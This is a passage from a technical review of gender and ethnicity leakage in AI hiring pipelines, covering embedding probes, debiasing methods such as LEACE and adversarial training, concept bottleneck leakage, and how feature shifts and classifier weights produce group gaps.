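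To test whether an embedding reveals group membership, a researcher collects texts by people whose group is known, trains a small model called a probe to predict the group from the embedding, and measures its accuracy on texts by other people. With two equally large groups, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Many studies instead report the AUC, which for gender is the probability that the probe gives a random woman a higher "female" score than a random man. Suppose three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two men score 0.6 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

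A probe may fail to predict gender from an embedding because the probe is too weak, even if the embedding contains the information. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, therefore treat the leakage they measure as a lower bound. A probe may also succeed without detecting any difference in how men and women write. If most nurses in the sample are women, for example, it can predict gender well just by recognising nurses.

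### Early findings on word vectors and biographies

The first research on this problem studied word vectors, an older kind of embedding that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Subtracting one vector from another often captures a relationship, so that

man − woman ≈ king − queen

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that vectors trained on Google News articles also gave

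man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's bias by how far its vector pointed along a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They then removed the part of the vector along that direction for words whose definitions don't specify a gender, such as "nurse". In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted a psychological test of implicit associations to word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their test measures, for example, whether female names lie closer to words about family and male names closer to words about careers. The vectors reproduced a range of known human biases.

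Removing the gender direction hides much of the bias without removing it. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined vectors from two debiasing methods, including Bolukbasi and colleagues' own. They took the 1,000 words that had originally leaned most towards either gender and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings for 92.5% of words with one method and 85.6% with the other. A nonlinear classifier trained on some of the debiased words predicted the leanings of others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

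In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied people rather than words, using a design close to the two-stage pipeline. They collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations, removed the first sentence of each, which stated the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. One classifier applied logistic regression to the average of the word vectors in each biography, another applied it to a list of which words appeared, and a third used a neural network.

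All three versions of the classifier tended to do worse for whichever sex was the minority in an occupation. The word-list version recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those correctly recognised, so an employer who used the classifier to find surgeons would have worsened the existing imbalance.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, pronouns and titles. The gaps shrank but remained large in some occupations, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. To check what information was left, they trained probes on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so the probes could not infer gender from an occupation such as nursing. The probes still predicted gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother", but too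 many other words had some correlation with gender to delete them all.

### What probes recover today

Newer embedding models still encode gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) probed nine of them on FairCVdb, a collection of 24,000 synthetic job profiles with short biographies. The probes predicted gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy from the original biographies, and with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy after names, pronouns and titles were removed. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had the highest accuracy in both cases, but the older GloVe word vectors still gave 75.7% after redaction, so the choice of model made only a modest difference. In Isley and colleagues' admissions study, redaction lowered the AUC for gender from 0.996 to 0.812.

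In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) traced a source of leakage that applicants don't control. They took 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service and paired each with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. Language models then wrote a résumé for each of the 1,200 combinations. Every name appeared with every profile, so any systematic difference between the men's and women's résumés came from how the model responded to the name.

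The researchers next deleted the names and personal details and merged gendered job titles, so that *Kaufmann* (salesman) and *Kauffrau* (saleswoman) became the same word. A logistic regression on the remaining words still predicted the gender of the deleted name, but its predictions of ethnicity stayed close to chance.

| Model that wrote the résumés | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
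| GPT-4o-mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

Much of the signal came from *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use *Fachmann*, the masculine form, and Gemini tended to use *Profi* (professional). Merging *Fachmann* with the feminine *Fachfrau* could not remove this signal, because it lay in how often the models used either word instead of *Fachkraft*. The probe needed about five words on average to reach an AUC of 0.900 for GPT-4o-mini.

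The features in this study were weighted word counts, not embeddings. Embeddings might also capture differences in style, or they might blur the distinction between near-synonyms. The finding still matters for pipelines where one language model summarises or reorganises a file before another embeds it. If the first model's input includes the applicant's name, its word choices in the summary can reveal the applicant's gender. Deleting the name afterwards won't remove that information, so the pipeline has to remove the name before any model processes the file.

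The weak result for ethnicity is consistent with the near-perfect scores in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. Leininger and colleagues changed only each applicant's name and kept the other facts fixed, and a Turkish name had little effect on how the models wrote. The résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact* contained facts that pointed to ethnicity, such as languages spoken, and an applicant who speaks Turkish will often mention it.

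### Ranking résumés by similarity

Some recruitment systems rank applicants without a trained classifier, using the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the job advertisement and each résumé. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Recent audits of this design are less conclusive than the probing studies.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested such a ranker at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. The researchers created 100 fictitious candidates for five jobs and added cues to sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. The cues changed the average similarity by only 0.0013 to 0.0074. None of the 90 tests failed the researchers' thresholds, but four were borderline.

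This is less reassuring than it seems. In each test, as many candidates entered the ten-person shortlists as left them, which implies that all 100 candidates had received the same cue and that none competed against candidates without it. The 8% to 16% turnover therefore measures how unstable the shortlists were, not whether the cue put candidates at a disadvantage. The similarity scores do compare candidates with and without the cue, but whether a shift of 0.007 matters depends on how close the candidates' scores were. A language model had also condensed each résumé before it was embedded and may have dropped some of the cues. Yashwant and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method, not as findings about a deployed system.

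Average similarity between embeddings can be a misleading measure of bias because it depends on how spread out all the embeddings are, whoever wrote the texts. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) compared men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions. Their average similarity was 0.78 with the embedding model E5-Base and 0.60 with a version trained to imitate a teacher model, which would suggest a large increase in bias. But the difference became unstable and sometimes reversed when Yadav subtracted the average embedding from every biography or removed the strongest directions that the biographies shared. A second test, on stereotyped sentences, did suggest more bias for some categories. Probes are less exposed to the problem with average similarity, since subtracting the same numbers from everyone's embedding doesn't change how well a linear probe can separate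 two groups.

Yadav also found a statistical error that could affect other audits. Comparing every man's biography with every woman's produced up to 290 million pairs from a few thousand biographies. Treating these pairs as independent made a trivial difference of 0.0046 look highly statistically significant.

Training a ranker can widen the gap between groups in its rankings. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a résumé matcher whose developers removed gender from the training data and then restored it. Restoring it increased the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%, although only around 15% of the résumés stated a gender. In a variant trained on harder examples, the gap grew by about 6%. Men had written 72% of the training résumés, and the developers suspect that imbalances in the data were a major cause.

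### Redacting the text

Redaction deletes or replaces words that state or suggest a person's group. It guarantees only that the listed words are gone, so a probe, linear or not, may still be able to predict the group. The accuracies of 75% to 80% on FairCVdb show how much information about the group can remain.

Redaction works better in practice than this suggests. It removes the strongest cues to group membership before any model can use them, so it helps with every kind of downstream classifier. *Bias in Bios* found that it narrowed the gaps between men and women with almost no loss of accuracy. Unlike the other methods, it also needs no data on anyone's group.

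### Projecting out a linear direction

A second approach leaves the text alone and edits the embeddings. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, which yields a list of weights w. Scaling w to length 1 and writing x for an embedding, the method replaces x with

x′ = x − (w · x) w

This erases everything the classifier used. A new linear classifier can often still predict gender from a slightly different direction, so the method repeats the step until no linear classifier does noticeably better than chance.

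*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed a single direction from the embeddings, the one joining the two groups' average embeddings. This hid group membership from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the rest of the embedding less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one step is enough. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average embedding. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear predictor outputs b + w · x, so its average output for a group is b + w · μ, where μ is the group's average embedding. If μ is the same for women and men, so is the average output. For the usual loss functions, including logistic regression's, replacing a group's varied outputs with their average never increases the expected loss. Giving everyone that average output therefore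 does at least as well as the linear predictor. LEACE equalises the averages with the linear edit that changes the embeddings least.

This guarantee suits the two-stage pipeline, because the downstream classifier is usually linear too. After erasure, no choice of weights can give one group a higher average score than the other. But the classifier can still accept the two groups at different rates. If four women score 3, 3, 3 and 3, and four men score 1, 1, 4 and 6, both groups average 3, yet a cut-off of 2.5 accepts all the women and half the men.

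The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the averages, so the averages may differ again for new applicants. It does not cover nonlinear probes, which can recover a group from patterns other than its average, as Gonen and Goldberg's did after a simpler projection. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to address this by using a neural network as the probe and moving each embedding to a point where that network can no longer distinguish the groups, but a different network might still do so.

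### Adversarial training

Adversarial methods remove group information while a scoring model trains. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used a network whose first layers, the encoder, turn the embedding and other facts from the CV into a new set of features. One branch predicts the hiring score from these features, and another predicts gender. Each training step improves the gender branch but also adjusts the encoder to make its features less useful for predicting gender. A setting λ controls how much weight this adjustment gets relative to accuracy on the hiring score.

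The network was trained on scores that FairCVdb's creators had deliberately biased against women. With embeddings from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, ordinary training on the original biographies put about 23 people from the less represented sex in the top 100. Adversarial training raised this to 40, while redaction without adversarial training gave 42. Adversarial training made the results fairer for all nine embedding models on the original biographies, but its effects on redacted biographies were inconsistent.

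Adversarial training does not guarantee that any class of probe will fail to recover gender. It shows only that one gender branch, trained for a limited time, predicted gender poorly, and a stronger or separately trained probe may do better. It also replaces the logistic regression with a neural network, or at least puts one in front of it, so designers lose much of the simplicity that attracted them to two stages. In image recognition, Wang and colleagues used an adversarial method to reduce the amplification of gender bias by 53% to 67%, while accuracy fell by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

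### Why complete removal forces equal selection rates

Suppose a method did remove everything, so that the features X were statistically independent of the group A. The decision is some function h of the features, and therefore

P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) = P(h(X) = 1) = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1)

If the features have the same distribution in both groups, any range of feature values contains the same share of each group. Any classifier that uses only these features therefore satisfies demographic parity, meaning that it accepts the same share of each group, whatever its cut-off.

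Equal interview rates may be unwelcome if the groups differ in qualifications. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from group A are qualified, and 20 of 100 from group B. An employer with 70 interviews could ideally see every qualified applicant and nobody else. If the features are independent of group membership, the employer will interview 35 people from each group on average. At least 15 qualified people in group A then miss out, while at least 15 unqualified people in group B get interviews. But if the figures of 50 and 20 reflect managers' biased judgments and the groups are equally qualified, equal rates are closer to what an accurate system would give.

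Linear erasure runs into a version of the same problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that when group and outcome are associated, erasure across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal about the outcome or leave the group detectable among people with the same outcome. To see why, let m₁ be the average linear score of qualified applicants and m₀ that of unqualified ones, and suppose these averages are the same in both groups. Group A's average score is then 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₀, and group B's is 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀. The gap is

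0.3 × (m₁ − m₀)

Erasure makes the gap zero, which requires m₁ = m₀, so qualified and unqualified people get the same score on average. The score can keep some of the signal only if we drop the assumption and let equally qualified people in the two groups get different scores.

He and colleagues confirmed this with images. In chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE erased the tube from the embeddings, a probe could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative, which equalises the averages separately for each diagnosis, recovered most of the lost accuracy. Within each diagnosis, it did not leak much more information about the tube than LEACE did. An employer using this method would need to know which past applicants were truly qualified, and hiring records may not show that.

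### Decoding and use

A successful probe shows that information about the group is available to the classifier, but the classifier may not use it. For example, an embedding might have two entries, one that encodes gender perfectly and one that encodes experience. A probe for gender would have an AUC of 1, but a classifier with a weight of 0 on the gender entry and 1 on the experience entry would ignore gender.

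Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, came close to testing this directly. They computed embeddings of the FairCVdb biographies with BERT, an early language model that they kept fixed, and trained a small neural network to score the candidates, once with unbiased scores as labels and once with scores biased against women. They then shortlisted the top 500 candidates. They repeated the biased training with revealing words masked, and with an adversarial method. The last two columns show the share of the best men and women, by unbiased score, who made the shortlist.

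| Training labels | Men in shortlist | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 48.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% |
| Biased | 69.4% | 87.6% | 54.8% |
| Biased, revealing words masked | 50.8% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| Biased, adversarial training | 54.2% | 86.4% | 79.6% |

The embeddings in the first two rows were identical, so they contained the same information about gender. With unbiased labels, gender did not help the network predict the scores, and the shortlist was nearly balanced. With biased labels it did help, and men took more than two thirds of the places. The labels therefore determined whether the network used the gender information in the embeddings to discriminate. The experiment is artificial in that its designers knew the labels were biased and by how much, which an employer would not.

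Even a classifier that uses gender may not recognise one gender better than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations where it recognised men and women about equally well. *LEACE* notes that a model cannot use a concept unless its inputs contain information about it. A probe's failure to detect a concept is therefore evidence that the downstream classifier cannot use it, provided the probe is at least as powerful as the classifier and has enough data. A linear probe is powerful enough if the classifier is a logistic regression.

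A correspondence test can show whether a classifier uses information about group membership. When De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped the pronouns and other gender markers in each biography and removed the first names, the predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of people when the features were a word list and for 12.2% when they were averaged word vectors. Both classifiers were logistic regressions, so the difference came from the features.

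## Group membership hidden in named features

Named features can carry information about gender, as embeddings can, even when they seem unrelated to it. A classifier might receive only a 4 for clarity and a 3 for leadership, but gender may have influenced either score. A feature's name describes what the designer asked the extractor to measure, not everything that can affect the score.

### Concept bottleneck models

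Most research on what named features contain is about concept bottleneck models. One part of such a model scores an input on a list of named features, called concepts, and the other part predicts the label from those scores alone. A bird classifier might estimate whether a bird has a curved beak and red wings, then predict the species from these estimates. A person who notices a wrong score can correct it and rerun the prediction, which researchers call an intervention.

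In a two-stage pipeline with a rubric, a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) counts this combination as a concept bottleneck model. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) presents one for text and other data. A language model answers questions such as whether a doctor's note describes an elderly patient, and logistic regression makes a prediction from the answers.

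Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these models don't restrict information as their name implies. Training pushes each score to predict its concept, but nothing prevents the score from also containing other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective.

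### Honest proxies and concept leakage

A named feature can be a proxy for group membership even if the extractor scores it perfectly. Suppose half the applicants are women and half are men, 60% of the women and 30% of the men have done public service, and the extractor gets every case right. Two-thirds of the applicants with public service are then women, so someone who knows only this feature can guess an applicant's gender better than chance.

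Concept leakage occurs when a score depends on something other than the trait it is named after. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that sorts photographs of celebrities by sex. Its score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the classifier predict "male". In a hiring pipeline, a clarity score would leak if it rose because a résumé mentioned rugby. Extractor bias, where the score shifts with the applicant's group, is a form of concept leakage.

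The two problems need different remedies. A more accurate extractor would remove rugby's effect on the clarity score but leave the public service feature unchanged. When a feature is accurate but still a proxy for group membership, the designer has to decide whether the trait matters enough for the job to justify its effect on each group.

### Measuring leakage

Researchers define leakage using information theory. The entropy H(y) measures how uncertain we are about the label y, and the mutual information I(c, y) measures how much that uncertainty falls once we know the feature c. Write c for the true value of a concept and ĉ for the extractor's score. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, say that a concept leaks information about the label if

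I(ĉ, y) > I(c, y)

Their leakage score is the difference between the two sides divided by H(y), or zero if the difference is negative. They also measure whether the scores for two concepts are more closely related than the true concepts are, a pattern that resembles the halo effect.

A score can contain extra information and still fail this test, if it measures its own concept so badly that the loss cancels the gain. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring what the scores add once the true concepts are known:

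I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They estimate this by comparing how well two classifiers predict the label, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true concepts plus the scores. They tested mostly on synthetic data, and some small samples gave negative estimates, which should be impossible.

Debole and colleagues use a more practical measure. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. They train one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted values, and repeat as they add more concepts. The concepts leak if the classifier trained on predicted values performs much better than the other when both use only nearly irrelevant concepts.

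To assess fairness, we can replace the label in these measures with the group A, then compare I(ĉ, A) for the extracted score ĉ with I(c, A) for the feature's true value c. If the true value is correlated with group membership and the extractor scores the feature perfectly, the two quantities are equal and above zero. If the score also contains information about group membership that the true value doesn't, I(ĉ, A) can be larger.

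For example, suppose half the women and half the men in a pool have shown leadership. The extractor gives women 0.8 if they have shown it and 0.1 if they haven't, and gives men 0.9 and 0.2. If we round each score to a yes or no, every answer is correct and the answers contain no information about sex. But the unrounded scores reveal everyone's sex, because only women get 0.8 or 0.1.

Checking the scores' accuracy would not reveal this problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the label with 100% accuracy. They then replaced the scores fed to each model's final stage with the true concept values. One model did as well as a classifier trained on the true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second model had relied on details of the scores that the true values did not contain.

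### Soft scores, yes/no answers and many weak features

The leadership example depends on soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues give a similar example with birds. A person asked whether a bird has a grey breast answers 0 if it doesn't. A soft model might give 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head, and that score helps to identify the species.

Soft scores can be informative even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts that should have been of little help. With soft scores, it did much better than chance because the scores preserved some of the structure of the original image.

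Rounding every score to yes or no removes much of this extra information. Parisini and colleagues treat leakage as impossible when a model uses yes/no concepts and its two parts are trained separately, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that still found leakage with yes/no concepts, though it was weaker. A yes/no answer can still depend on group membership if the extractor makes more mistakes about one group. For example, if the extractor misses leadership only in women's files, a "no" is evidence that the applicant is a woman.

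Small differences also add up across features. Suppose a rubric has 50 yes/no items, and the extractor answers yes to each for 55% of men and 45% of women. A single item lets us guess an applicant's sex with 55% accuracy. If the items are independent within each sex, counting the yeses raises this to about 76%, and with 400 items it would be about 98%. Real items overlap, so the accuracy would be lower, but a designer who checks one item at a time could easily miss this combined effect. The arithmetic is the same whether the differences come from leakage or genuine proxies.

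### Accuracy that the concepts cannot explain

An audit of the field's standard benchmark suggests that leakage is common. The benchmark has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and a paid worker recorded the visible traits in each one. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers directly on these records. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%.

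The workers' records contain mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. But much of the difference seems to come from parts of the photograph unrelated to the named trait. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted an image model to small patches of the photograph, the accuracy of a classifier using the model's concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the model often used the bird's head to score traits of its body, wings and tail.

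The usual way of training these models encourages this. Researchers give every photograph of a species the same concept values, even if a trait isn't visible, and these values match the workers' records only about 82% of the time. A model can therefore score perfectly by recognising the species and looking up its typical traits. An extractor would be stereotyping in the same way if it recognised what kind of person had written an application and scored leadership by what is typical of such people.

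Skirzyński and colleagues found similar behaviour in a synthetic task of sorting pictures of robots into two types. A standard concept model was 71.9% accurate with concept labels from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true values lowered accuracy to 53.6%, barely better than guessing. Rounding the model's own concept scores to yes or no lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The classifier had therefore been relying on information in the exact scores, not on whether each concept was present. With accurate concept labels, corrections raised the same kind of model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

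### Gender bias in recognising activities

*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether named features reduce gender bias, using 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling. Men appeared in 51.9% of the photographs overall, but within each activity the more common sex made up 61.5% on average.

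GPT-3 generated concepts for recognising the activities. Filtering them by length and similarity left 1,976, mostly objects and places such as "kettle", "beach" and "piano". CLIP scored each photograph by how closely its embedding matched each concept's embedding. A linear classifier, trained with a penalty that set many of its weights to zero, predicted the activity from these scores. For comparison, the researchers trained a dense classifier directly on CLIP's image embeddings. They also used zero-shot classification, in which CLIP matched photographs to activity names without further training.

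The researchers measured bias by how well another model could guess a person's sex from the predicted activity alone. Some guesses would succeed even with a perfect classifier, because men and women do different activities in the photographs. They therefore added random errors to the true activities until these were as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions, and measured how well a model could guess sex from the result. Bias amplification is how much more accurate the guesses are with the classifier's predictions than with the altered true activities.

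| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 30.74% | 7.12% |
| Dense classifier on embeddings | 44.10% | 8.68% |
| Dense classifier, adversarial training | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept classifier | 41.51% | 8.19% |
| Concept classifier, adversarial training | 40.06% | 6.87% |
| Concept classifier, strongest scores only | 43.35% | 7.84% |
| Concept classifier, strongest scores only, adversarial training | 42.69% | 6.29% |

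Switching from embeddings to named concepts reduced bias amplification by only half a percentage point, although few of the concepts were related to gender. Adversarial training on the embeddings reduced it by about three times as much.

One photograph of a person frying food shows how concepts can carry more information than their names suggest. The concepts that contributed most to the classifier's prediction were sensible, such as a stove, a kitchen and an oven. But 332 concepts contributed, and the weakest 307 together had about as much influence as the strongest eight. When Tong and colleagues kept only the top 25, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking", so the main contributions alone don't explain why the classifier chose "frying".

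To find gendered concepts to remove, the researchers trained the concept model to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the largest weights. Some were clearly related to gender, such as "necktie" for men and "blouse" for women, but "clay" and "a mat" also predicted men, and "a mixer" predicted women. The researchers also had a language model rate the concepts for gender bias, and removed the 46 it rated most biased.

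Removing concepts and retraining the classifier did not reduce the bias. Tong and colleagues suggest that the retrained classifier used gender information in the remaining concepts. This is plausible because, if gender helps to predict the activity labels, retraining will favour any combination of concepts that can replace the missing ones. They then kept the old weights and set the removed concepts to zero only at test time. This reduced bias amplification by 0.5 points for the 50 concepts with the largest gender weights and by 0.3 points for the language model's 46, but lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. The contrast with retraining supports their explanation, but they did not trace which concepts replaced the removed ones.

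Keeping only the strongest concept scores for each photograph worked better and requires no data on anyone's gender. Combining this with adversarial training, which does require such data, reduced bias amplification to 6.29%. That is 28% lower than the dense classifier's but still far from zero, and accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

### The dispute over whether leakage is a defect

Parisini and colleagues consider leakage a danger in high-stakes decisions. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts records this. The model may learn to encode this information in its score for grade, so a doctor who corrects the grade could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

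*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. One model in the paper identified birds using 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. It reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the restricted model did, and its accuracy improved when people corrected those predictions. On average, about 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models.

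He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra information must cover everything in the input that helps predict the label but that the concepts miss. It must also be separate from the part of each score that represents the concept, so that correcting a concept has the intended effect. Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be benign, but say that judging a particular case requires knowing where the extra information comes from.

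This defence works better for birds than for hiring. A bird's species is a fact, so any information that helps predict it is useful. In hiring, the labels might be past decisions by managers who favoured men. An applicant's sex would then help predict the label, so the first condition would require the extra information to include whatever can be inferred about sex from the applicant's file. Leakage could be benign by this definition and still pass on the managers' bias. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models may learn shortcuts that make them unfair, but sets the issue aside because it affects neural networks in general.

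Almudévar and colleagues try to prevent other information from leaking into a concept's score. During training, they penalise the score to the extent that it differs from what the true concept alone would predict. This requires true concept values and an extractor that the designer can train, but a pipeline that prompts a commercial language model usually has neither.

### What carries over to prompted language models

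Feng and colleagues note that leakage is especially likely when the extractor and the classifier are trained together. Training then adjusts the extractor to reduce errors in predicting the label, so it can learn to put information about the label into the scores. A prompted language model usually avoids this because its weights stay fixed and its prompt includes managers' past hiring decisions only if the designer adds them. If the designer leaves them out, decisions biased against women can't change how the model scores clarity.

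In some text systems, the labels do affect the scores. The system in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) links each concept to a class and scores the concept by its similarity to the text. If the text belongs to a different class, the system changes the score to zero. It then trains a language model to reproduce the corrected scores. If a hiring system linked "initiative" to successful applicants in this way, the model would learn to score initiative as zero for everyone whom managers had rejected.

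Some kinds of leakage can occur even when the extractor never sees the labels. In the activity experiment, CLIP's weights were fixed and only the linear classifier learned from the labels. Even the zero-shot version, which wasn't trained on the labels, had a bias amplification of 7.12%. But that experiment used nearly 2,000 soft scores for each photograph. A rubric of 20 items scored from 1 to 5 can carry much less extra information, unless the designer passes the model's probability for each answer to the classifier.

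A language model can often infer an applicant's group when it scores a résumé, and not only from the languages listed. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine open models on résumés without names and kept the listed languages the same for everyone. The models still identified the applicant's group 75.7% of the time overall. They were always right when the cues were most obvious, but with the faintest cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models. The choice of extractor therefore matters most when the cues are subtle.

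A model that can infer a person's group may not use it in scoring. *Guilt by Association* (2026) offers indirect evidence that irrelevant details can affect a language model's output. Its prompts mention a detail, such as a liking for koalas, and then ask for something unrelated, such as a favourite food. Every model's answers moved towards the detail more often than chance, even when the prompt attributed it to a different person. The models were completing sentences, not filling in a rubric, but a mention of netball might influence a leadership score in a similar way. A halo effect could then spread that influence to other scores.

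The admissions study by Isley and colleagues is the closest test of a prompted rubric. They used GPT-5 models to extract features and trained classifiers on admissions scores to which they had added varying amounts of bias against women. Changing the apparent gender of an application had virtually no effect on the predictions, however much bias they had added. This is good evidence that names, pronouns and similar cues didn't affect the decision through the rubric.

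However, the rubric in that study was unusually factual. Of the 396 items, 335 covered academic records, such as courses and grades, and only 14 rated essay quality. A short rubric about leadership and communication would give the language model more room for judgement. The test also left cues such as hobbies and choice of degree unchanged, so it could not detect any effect they had on the scores.

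None of these studies measures how much more group information a prompted model's scores contain than accurate scores would. Researchers could test this by having careful readers score the same applications on the same rubric, then training one probe to predict gender from the readers' scores and another to predict it from the model's. If both probes did equally well, the likely explanation would be that accurate scores also correlate with gender, while a more accurate probe on the model's scores would suggest that they leak gender information beyond what the rubric measures. The readers would need to work from files without names or other obvious cues, because their own biases could add gender information to their scores and make the model look better than it is.

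## How the simple classifier turns features into group gaps

The downstream classifier may receive features that are biased or that reveal which group a person belongs to. How much these features affect its decisions depends on its weights. The weights depend on the labels, what the rubric leaves out, and how accurately the extractor measures what the rubric includes.

### Shift times weight

In a correspondence test, call the average difference between the two versions of a file on one feature that feature's shift. For a linear classifier, the average gap in the final score is

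gap = (shift₁ × weight₁) + (shift₂ × weight₂) + …

Isley and colleagues prove this for linear regression in one line. Both versions of a file get the same baseline, so it cancels and only the differences in the features remain.

The hiring formula gives experience a weight of 0.5, clarity 0.3 and leadership 0.2. Imagine an extractor that scores the male version of a file the same as the female version on experience, 0.2 points higher on clarity and 0.1 higher on leadership. Then

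gap = (0 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.08

With the halo effect described earlier, which raises all three scores by 0.2, the gap is 0.2.

A shift in a feature doesn't affect the score if the feature's weight is zero. Shifts can also cancel. Suppose the extractor favours men by 0.2 on clarity and women by 0.3 on leadership, and the classifier's weights are 0.3 for clarity and 0.2 for leadership. The shifts then contribute 0.06 and −0.06 to the gap between men and women, so the test shows no gap. But the extractor is still biased, and a gap will appear when the employer refits the weights for a job where leadership matters more.

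With logistic regression, the formula gives the gap in the weighted sum, before the S-shaped curve converts that sum to a probability. The curve is steepest in the middle, so adding 0.08 to the sum raises a probability of 50% to 52% but raises a probability of 95% only to 95.4%.

The effect of a 0.08-point gap on a 5-point scale depends on the interview cut-off. Suppose the male versions of 1,000 women's files have final scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how many of the women would get an interview if the female versions scored lower by each amount.

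| Gap in score | Interviews with a cut-off of 3.6 | Interviews with a cut-off of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 500 |
| 0.08 | 87 | 436 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 345 |

With the higher cut-off, a gap of 0.08 means that 28 women miss out on an interview, about a quarter of those who would otherwise have had one. With the lower cut-off, 64 women miss out, but they are only 13% of those who would otherwise have had an interview. A small gap in scores therefore produces a large relative gap in interviews when the employer is selective.

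The table assumes that every application shifts by the same amount. If the extractor marks down only weak applications, which would fail anyway, the average gap may be 0.08 without changing any decisions. Many more decisions can change with the same average gap if the extractor marks down only applications near the cut-off.

### Biased labels

So far the weights have been fixed. Isley and colleagues derive a second formula for the case where the labels used to fit them are biased. They assume that each label equals the applicant's true quality plus an error whose average depends only on the applicant's group, and that the classifier is ideal, meaning it predicts the average label of applicants with the same features.

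As an example, take managers who rate men 0.3 points too high and women 0.3 points too low. The classifier isn't told anyone's gender, but the features give some indication of it. Among past applicants with one combination of features, 70% were men, so on average their labels were too high by

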